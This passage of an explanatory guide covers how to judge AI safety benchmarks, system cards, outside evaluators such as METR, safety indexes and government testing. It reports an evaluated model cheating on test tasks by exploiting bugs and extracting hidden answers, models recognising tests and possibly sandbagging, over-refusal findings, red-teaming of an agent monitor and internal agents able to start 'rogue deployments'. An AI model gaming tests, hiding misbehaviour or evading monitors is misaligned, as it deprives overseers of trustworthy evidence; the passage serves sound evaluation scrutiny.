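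Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the papers took all their tasks from whatever data was easy to get. They report that 27.0% did so in part, though it is unclear whether this includes the 12.3%. An exam that forbids calculators, for example, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles harder arithmetic. Only 17.1% of the papers used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

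For scoring, 81.3% of the papers relied at least partly on exact matching, which requires an answer to be identical to the key. This works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but it can also penalize a model for its formatting. Another 17.1% had a language model mark at least some of the answers, which introduces that model's own errors. Slightly more than half of the papers (53.4%) offered at least some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

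Only 8.1% of the papers, or about 36, tested alignment, so the review mostly covers tests of ability. It also left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, which may be better or worse than the ones it covered. Anyone who knows the number of questions in a benchmark can work out a rough margin of error, so a benchmark without error bars is not necessarily a bad one.

The review ends with an eight-part checklist for people who build benchmarks. It works equally well for someone reading a score. The imaginary company's result, 81% on 300 virology questions, would raise these questions:

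| Bean and colleagues' advice | Question about the virology score |
|---|---|
| Define the quality | Is it knowledge of viruses, or the ability to help an amateur grow one? |
| Measure only that quality | Did the model lose marks for its formatting or for refusing? |
| Use representative tasks | Who chose the 300 questions, and from what larger set? |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Did they come from a university exam or an older benchmark? |
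| Prepare for contamination | Could the model have seen the questions or answers in training? |
| Use statistics | What is the margin? (For 81% of 300, about 4.4 points.) |
| Analyze the errors | Did the model fail on trivia or on the steps that matter most for misuse? |
| Justify the validity | Has anyone shown that people do more in a laboratory with help from a high-scoring model? |

The company can answer the first seven at its desk. The last one needs an experiment with people.

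### Whether tests of the same quality agree

Researchers can check a benchmark by comparing its results with those of other tests. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same quality give similar results, as two working thermometers in the same room do. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different qualities give less similar results. For example, a test of honesty that ranks people in the same order as a test of arithmetic might be testing arithmetic instead.

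Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety and 17 on capability. They gave a common label, such as "refusal" or "reasoning", to benchmarks whose makers claimed to measure roughly the same thing. They ran 53 models on every benchmark, ranked the models on each one, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

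$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on a refusal test, and 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd and 5th on a chemistry exam. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. On a second refusal test, the same models come 4th, 2nd, 5th, 1st and 3rd. The squared differences between the two refusal tests add up to 26, so $\rho = -0.3$. The first refusal test's ranking is closer to the chemistry exam's than to the second refusal test's, so a buyer should be wary of the label.

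The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis, four because they no longer separated the best models from the middling ones and four because answer formatting made their rankings unreliable. Among the remaining 48, the capability tests ranked the models fairly similarly. Tests with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", gave rankings about as similar as tests with the same label did.

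The safety tests agreed less with one another. Correlations among tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content were often near or below zero. The same model might look cautious on one refusal benchmark and careless on another. Since companies choose which scores go into their system cards, they have some room to pick the flattering ones.

Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers that a language model marks, also tended to rank models alike. In a joint estimate, format had about twice the effect of subject (0.275 against 0.138).

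One item in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, asks who is strong, and offers "not answerable" as a choice. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ as their only bias result.

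As Desai and colleagues point out, safety tests that agree only weakly can still be good tests, because safety may have many parts that have little to do with one another. Doctors sensibly add up separate signs of a newborn's health even though those signs need not rise and fall together. The study used only tests that a computer can mark after a single exchange, which excludes long conversations and tasks where a model acts by itself. Its results held up when models from before and after October 2024 were examined separately, so a few odd models are unlikely to explain them. Whatever the cause of the weak agreement, a reader can't treat a score on one refusal test as a measure of refusal in general.

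Some of these tests did pass. Benchmarks for over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests, were clearly distinct from refusal benchmarks, and scores on the two were strongly negatively correlated. Models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal score, so a company that quotes one score should also quote the other.

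### Safety scores that follow capability

In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely tracked a general capability score. They warned of "safetywashing," in which a developer presents a higher safety score as progress on safety when the increase came from ordinary capability gains. Desai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior, where model rankings matched those on capability tests more closely than those on other tests with the same label.

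A higher score may reflect a real improvement, since a more capable model may understand its safety training better. But the same model may also be more useful to a criminal, so a rising score on a test of ethical knowledge doesn't show whether the risk has gone up or down.

Comparing a company's model with equally capable rivals helps show whether its safety work raised its score. Suppose the company's ethics score rises from 70% to 80% between two versions. If rival models of about the same general ability also score 80%, the company's safety work probably had little to do with the rise. If the rivals score 70%, the company has a better case that its safety work helped.

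### Deciding what counts as harm

Someone testing whether a model is harmless has to decide which answers count as harmful. One grader might fail any answer that names a toxic chemical, while another fails only answers that give working instructions. The same 600 answers could produce a harm rate of 10% or 1%, and the margin of error would not account for that difference.

A written scale lets readers see how a benchmark grades its questions. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous science questions, rates each question from 1 to 5. The rating combines two four-step scales, one of which grades the question's apparent intent, from defensive work up to open weapon-making. A committee of three language models applied the scale and matched the human experts' rating in 91.38% of cases, and in the rest it differed by one level.

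That is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the scale is right. *SciHazard* gives every question with a defensive purpose the lowest rating, however dangerous the subject, and someone planning an attack can easily claim a defensive purpose. A company that cites this kind of score should also show what happens when people lie about their reasons.

### Leaked questions and broken ones

Models learn from collections of text that may include benchmark questions and their answers, so a model can get a question right from memory. This is called contamination, and Bean and colleagues note that it can happen even when a developer acts in good faith. Developers also try many techniques and keep the ones that raise a well-known score, so a model can become unusually good at one test without having seen its questions.

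Writing new questions is one way to check whether a model has learned a test's existing ones. For GSM8K, a well-known set of school math problems, other researchers wrote similar problems and found that scores dropped significantly, probably because models had learned some of the originals. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private to prevent this. Even new questions may not be enough when a test draws on published research. Infobae reports that OpenAI could not rule out that its models had seen the papers behind its medicinal chemistry problems.

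Faulty questions cause the opposite error, because a correct answer gets no marks. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix, with automatic tests to check whether each fix works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable version of an older benchmark, after human reviewers had vetted the problems. The company said this mattered because the ability to do such work unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its safety framework.

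In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those problems, which its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the automatic tests required particular details of the code and rejected solutions that worked.

The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could solve those fairly, and all the others were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The Chinese version of the announcement, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), puts the best score at 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The apparent slowdown in AI progress may have been partly a limit of the test. The audit covered only problems that the model tended to fail, so it doesn't show how many of the other 362 accept wrong solutions.

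OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too. It warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers make for releasing a model. OpenAI has a stake in these scores, since customers use them to compare it with its rivals. But Epoch AI, a research group that runs SWE-bench Verified itself, also labels that benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

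In a test of dangerous ability, broken questions do more damage than leaked ones. They make a model look less dangerous than it is, so the company may release it too soon. Leaked questions make the model look more dangerous, and the company may add safeguards that it doesn't need. If a benchmark has both problems, the errors can offset each other and produce a believable score by accident.

### Scores near the ceiling

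A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. This is tolerable for a refusal test. If every recent model refuses 99% of a set of crude requests, the test won't identify the safest one, but a new model that refuses only 80% has an obvious problem.

Saturation matters more in tests of dangerous knowledge, because only a low score is evidence of safety. A model that can't answer basic questions about toxic chemicals is unlikely to guide someone through making one. If it can answer them, the test doesn't show whether it could also give that guidance, and the company needs a harder test.

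The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the developer gave models 408 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that might be relevant to weapons. The models answered between 58.6% and 78.2% correctly, while random guessing would get 25%. If every answer came from either knowledge or a random guess, the models could answer between 45% and 71% of the questions without guessing. Scores this high can't rule out danger, but they don't prove it either, because the makers of the test left out the most sensitive information and asked about background knowledge and components instead. The scores should be read together with separate tests of refusal and harmful help, as they are in the report.

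### Models that recognize a test

A benchmark score is also poor evidence of safety if the model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Test questions often have giveaways, such as a neat list of options or a character who openly states his harmful plans. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

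Much more capable models have come out since, so humans may well have lost their lead. A model that recognizes a test might refuse dangerous requests more often than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse when a good score would lead to restrictions. But a model can also recognize a test without behaving differently, and one that notices a trick question may refuse for good reasons. Testers can check for a difference by disguising the same request as ordinary work and comparing the answers. If the gap is large, the original score is a poor guide to the model's behavior outside tests. Realistic questions like DualChem's should be harder to recognize as tests than openly malicious ones, which is another reason to write them.

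### What a sound benchmark can support

Benchmarks remain popular for good reasons, including their low cost. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip for their whole study of 53 models. Even at $5 an hour, that would cost $5,250, less than a week's pay for six biologists. A developer can also rerun a benchmark after every update and find out within hours if a change has weakened the model's refusals. Two companies that use the same questions, prompts and marking can compare their models, which they can't do if each hires its own experts to improvise tests.

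Outsiders can also repeat a public benchmark on any released model without the developer's permission, and they can check the test itself. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could inspect its problems. A private test with as many faults might have stayed in use for years. Ideally, a buyer would see scores from both a public test that anyone can examine and a private one whose questions no model has seen.

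The safest claims are narrow ones. Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K and concluded that it is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math questions, despite the leaked problems and the lack of an error analysis. They were less comfortable when people stretched the result to logical reasoning in general. The same discipline would help with the virology score:

| Claim about the virology model | What it would take to support it |
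|---|---|
| It answers about 81% of questions like these | Representative questions, correct marking and no leaks |
| It knows more virology than last year's model, which got 64% | The same questions and test conditions for both models |
| It knows too little to help with a dangerous virus | A low score on knowledge that the task really requires, after a serious effort to get the best out of the model |
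| It refuses dangerous requests from ordinary users | A large set of realistic requests, with the filters on, plus an over-refusal score |
| It cannot help an amateur grow a virus | A trial with amateurs, since no set of written questions is enough |

With a score of 81%, the company could probably defend the first two claims. It has no basis for the third, because the score is high. The last two need different tests. So does any claim about what a model can do when it acts by itself over many hours, which is why government testers give models simulated networks to attack as well as questions to answer.

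## Reading a company's own safety report

Developers publish many benchmark scores in system cards, and they choose what goes into them. A careful reader separates what the company measured from what it concluded, then asks how much of each an outsider could confirm.

### How a company produces a system card

The company usually runs most of the tests itself. Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's process in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his newsletter review of an early 2026 system card. One internal team tests for dangerous capabilities, a second criticizes its work, and the findings go to the officer responsible for the safety framework. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, makes the final decision. The second team may well catch mistakes, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to launch the model.

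The testers may not examine the same model that customers get. Anthropic tested partly trained snapshots of Opus 4.6 as well as the final model, according to a passage quoted in the second part of Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Early tests give a company time to react to a bad result, but later training can add abilities that a snapshot lacked.

Testers can also switch off safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though the production safeguards might still stop many of those requests. To test the model's ability to run covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, so that result is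 closer to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

The company then compares the results with its thresholds. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, explains that since February 2026 Anthropic has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two cards from the same year may therefore use the same label for different standards.

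Somebody outside management can sometimes request an external review of a company's safety report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could have requested one for the August report but had not. He thought it should request one next time.

Companies also correct their cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a changelog with a correction about the training data. In the first version, Anthropic reported training only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, when it had also used the public test set. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not used in training. Publishing the corrections is a good sign, but nobody outside the company could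 easily have found the mistake about the training data.

### The chemical and biological finding for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic divides dangerous chemical and biological capabilities into two levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model at that level could substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

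The CB-1 part of this finding counts against the company, which says it applies the same expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 as to two earlier models. A buyer has little reason to doubt such an admission, but the claim that the model falls short of CB-2 needs checking.

Anthropic supports that claim mostly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it had already judged to fall short of CB-2. The two models differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests, and Opus 5.5 did no better on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. But any mistake in the earlier judgment carries over to the new one. Small differences can also add up. If five successive models each score 4% higher than the one before, the fifth scores about 22% higher than the model that preceded the first.

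Outsiders can compare the scores that Anthropic publishes for the two models, and they can buy access to Opus 5.5 and try to get past its filters. But they can't measure what the model could do without its safeguards, because customers only get it with the safeguards on. They also can't easily check whether the model's remaining weaknesses would stop a skilled chemist, because that takes expert judgment as well as access.

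Outsiders have difficulty checking even a company's claim that its safeguards work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists from ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous conversations. It also revised upward its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who had relied on the earlier assessment was relying on classifiers that had this gap.

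### The finding on the speed of AI research

The Opus 5.5 card also addresses whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. If it is, dangerous abilities might arrive faster than companies can test for them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in this area but "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic's internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

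To measure this, the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. Suppose its models improve by 20 points a year on some index, up from 10, but it has also bought far more computing power. If the extra computing power alone would have raised progress to 15 points, AI has multiplied the pace by $20/15 \approx 1.33$. If the extra computing power would have raised it to only 11, the multiple is $20/11 \approx 1.82$, close to the threshold. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, and outsiders can't see most of the records that would help them estimate it.

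Tests with fixed tasks used to provide firmer evidence, but the models now do too well on them. Mowshowitz complains in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated, so its conclusion rests on impressions. He says Anthropic could not rule out the next level of ability for Opus 4.6 with its tests and relied on a survey of its employees. Employees know their jobs better than outside testers do, but they also have a stake in the launch.

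Anthropic adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". One of the testers was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 over 10 business days and gave it five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR used the tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR wrote that it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its results are some evidence for Anthropic's conclusion but not an independent ruling on it.

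An outsider who reads a company's full argument can find faults that a few test tasks would miss. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found that the report did not adequately support its rating of the risk as "very low", and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. METR could make this criticism without running new tests because it concerned the report's reasoning rather than the model.

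### An invited test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of what invited testers add, because METR was frank about its limits. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering (METR, 2026). Ordinary customers get neither the railfree version nor the raw text.

METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. The usual method is to fit a curve to its successes and failures:

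$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half. A capable model completes most short tasks, so the estimate of $h$ depends heavily on a few long ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of those. It found bugs in the test software, for example, and extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate depended on how it treated those attempts:

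| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust, but it still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator's conclusion can therefore depend partly on the company's own evidence.

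METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. Since OpenAI had caught and reported some fairly obvious misbehavior, METR thought the company would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to hide its misbehavior. Testers with brief access before a launch can't tell whether a model is behaving better or hiding what it does. As METR points out, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

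METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. The two sides informally understood that this review was only to check for secrets, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

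### How access and publication rights limit outside testers

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access and tokens (prepaid use of their models), which it also uses for research and engineering. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, so it could probably keep operating if it lost a developer's goodwill. A small firm whose revenue came from the companies it tested would have more reason to be polite to them.

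Even unpaid testers need the developer's permission to evaluate a model that exists only on the company's servers. METR has evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek's without the developers' involvement, since anyone could use them after release. A developer can also limit what testers assess. METR's work on Opus 5.5 did not assess the model's alignment, so it can't support any claim about whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends.

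METR's terms differed considerably from one job to the next in 2026:

| Job | What METR could use | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, a railfree version, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model through an API for 10 business days | Anthropic could review and edit it; METR signed off the final version |
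| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, October | Only the internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact it |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, for the review in the last row, Anthropic redacted nothing and METR made only minor changes that did not affect its conclusions. They called their work "relatively lightweight". A veto can affect the public record even when a company never uses it, because readers cannot tell how many reviews, if any, went unpublished.

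### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days and said assessors should have "editorial independence". But as late as October 5 both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals.

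Both companies objected to that description. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

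On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks at the company, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, another Reuters report, sets out the terms. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

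These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier work for Anthropic. The ban on architectural details is probably the most serious limit, since the way a company builds a model can affect how well anyone can monitor it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The article adds that Anthropic will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

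Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep METR's staff in the building or act on their findings.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

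Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Clubic lists financial independence from Anthropic among the company's requirements for evaluators. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Faculty's staff may do honest work, but readers of their reports should know about their parent company's joint project with Anthropic.

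OpenAI had not presented its own plan for embedded evaluators when Tom's Hardware wrote in mid-October. On October 22 METR published the results of a shorter project at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally and found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. In both cases a few weeks of access let outsiders find weaknesses that the companies could then fix, though a visit for one task covers much less than a permanent team would.

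### Proposals for levels of assurance and reporting standards

"Independently evaluated" can describe anything from a week of testing a chatbot to months of work inside a company, and some researchers want labels that tell buyers which they are getting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The highest level might be enough to support an agreement between rival governments. The paper suggests the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

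A hospital would learn from the level how thoroughly an auditor had looked. METR's 10 days with Opus 5.5 would probably reach the first level at most, however good the work was. A high level would not mean a good result, because a thorough auditor may find that a company's practices are poor.

Other proposals concern what a company should report. *STREAM* (2025) is a proposed reporting standard that initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Under it, developers should explain how each test relates to a threat, how they built and scored it, and how hard they tried to get the best performance from the model. They should also report the results, how people did on the same test, and how the results support the conclusion. If the imaginary chatbot company followed this standard, it would have to publish its 81% on virology along with details such as what expert virologists scored and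 whether the filter was on.

Evaluators need standards of their own. The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, disclose redactions and limits on access, and let evaluators publish promptly. OpenAI had suggested in September that companies and assessors agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Private interviews would probably add the most, because an employee may tell an outsider something that isn't in any document.

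Even complete reports can be hard to compare when each company designs its own tests. In *GPT 5.5* (thezvi), Mowshowitz judges OpenAI's system card much thinner than Anthropic's and argues that all the laboratories should run the same tests. Common tests would make reports easier to compare, but any flaws in them would affect every company's results, so each company should also keep some tests of its own.

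### Two rankings of the companies

The best-known comparison of safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

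| Company | July 2026 | Score | December 2025 | Existential safety, July | Information sharing, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
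| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | D- |

The letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because the Future of Life Institute gave it 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven experts had marked OpenAI a third of a grade higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much too wide to result from such a small difference in marking.

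The experts could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. Several of them have publicly called for stricter controls on AI. They also criticized companies for military work, which matters to many people but reveals little about whether a hospital's chatbot is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how individual models perform.

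The index is more useful for its details. The panel found that Google DeepMind had not made clear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives, and recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisers. A buyer can raise either point with the company concerned and ask what has changed since June.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only what companies disclose. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31. The researchers changed many of the indicators between editions, so part of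 the drop may reflect a harder test.

A high transparency score doesn't make a model safe. IBM does not build the most capable models, so it has fewer dangerous abilities to report and perhaps fewer secrets to protect. But when a company scores low, buyers have to find out more for themselves.

### Late, missing and incomplete reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card (Google's term for a system card). It called the release experimental and soon made the model available to free users. Google published a six-page card on April 16, 22 days after the release. Critics called the card sparse, and Google published a longer account later that month.

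In August, 60 British members of Parliament and peers signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had told journalists in the spring that it had tested the model before release and would publish a model card when the model left its experimental stage. Google replied to the letter that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by AISI and other outside testers.

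The complaint was largely about publication. Google may well have run every test it described, but private tests could not help the people who were already using the model. Google's defense also relied heavily on the word "experimental". A company can reasonably delay its report while a few hundred invited testers look for faults, but once anyone can use a model, its risks to the public are the same whatever the company calls the release.

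California requires a company to publish a report by launch day, except when it shares the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer might therefore try Google's argument again, but it would have trouble persuading a court that it had opened a chatbot to the whole public mainly for evaluation.

Sometimes a company releases a model without a system card. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, explaining that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI made that classification itself, though it may have been fair. A buyer who finds no card should ask whether the company tested that exact model or relied on results for an older one.

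Even a detailed card published promptly can leave out what happened before launch. Employees may use a new model for weeks or months before customers do, often with fewer restrictions and with access to the company's own code. The Future of Life Institute's panel recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used within the company. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, but the report only covers the period up to July 15, about a month before publication.

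METR tried to fill this gap with a pilot study of internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it more private information and more editorial independence than its earlier work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without the company's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made those deployments very hard to shut down, but expected that to become substantially easier for them within months.

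## Weighing a government test made under a voluntary agreement

Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and attacks, which METR and other private evaluators mostly lack. But AISI and CAISI, like METR, depend on the developer's agreement to get unreleased models. A company that writes "tested by the US government" in a system card may mean four weeks with an unfiltered model or three days with a filtered one.

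### One test from start to finish

The American agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding promising the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, now called CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

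In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier lab now takes part, though Meta was not on the list.

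NIST's announcements summarize the agreements without reproducing them. They omit how long a test lasts, who decides what to publish, how either side can withdraw, and what the renegotiation changed. No federal statute stops a company from withholding its next model from the testers. A company could also stay in the program and hand over a model only two days before launch, so a buyer should ask when the testers received it.

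Suppose the imaginary chatbot company signs an agreement and, four weeks before launch, gives CAISI two versions of its virology model: the one customers will get and one with the filter removed. With the filter on, the model refuses 95 of the testers' 100 dangerous questions. With the filter off, it answers 80 of the 100 correctly. Testers who had only the first version would not learn that the model can answer most of the questions. NIST says only that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so a reader can't assume that they did so for any particular test.

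The center tests mainly whether AI models can help with hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is probably the best reason to want a government test. An outside biologist can judge whether a method proposed by a chatbot looks plausible, but a government scientist with a security clearance may know whether it has ever worked.

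Next, the testers tell the company what they found. They might report that the filter misses questions written in Portuguese. The company might fix this before launch, or it might decide the fix can wait, since the agreements aim at what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

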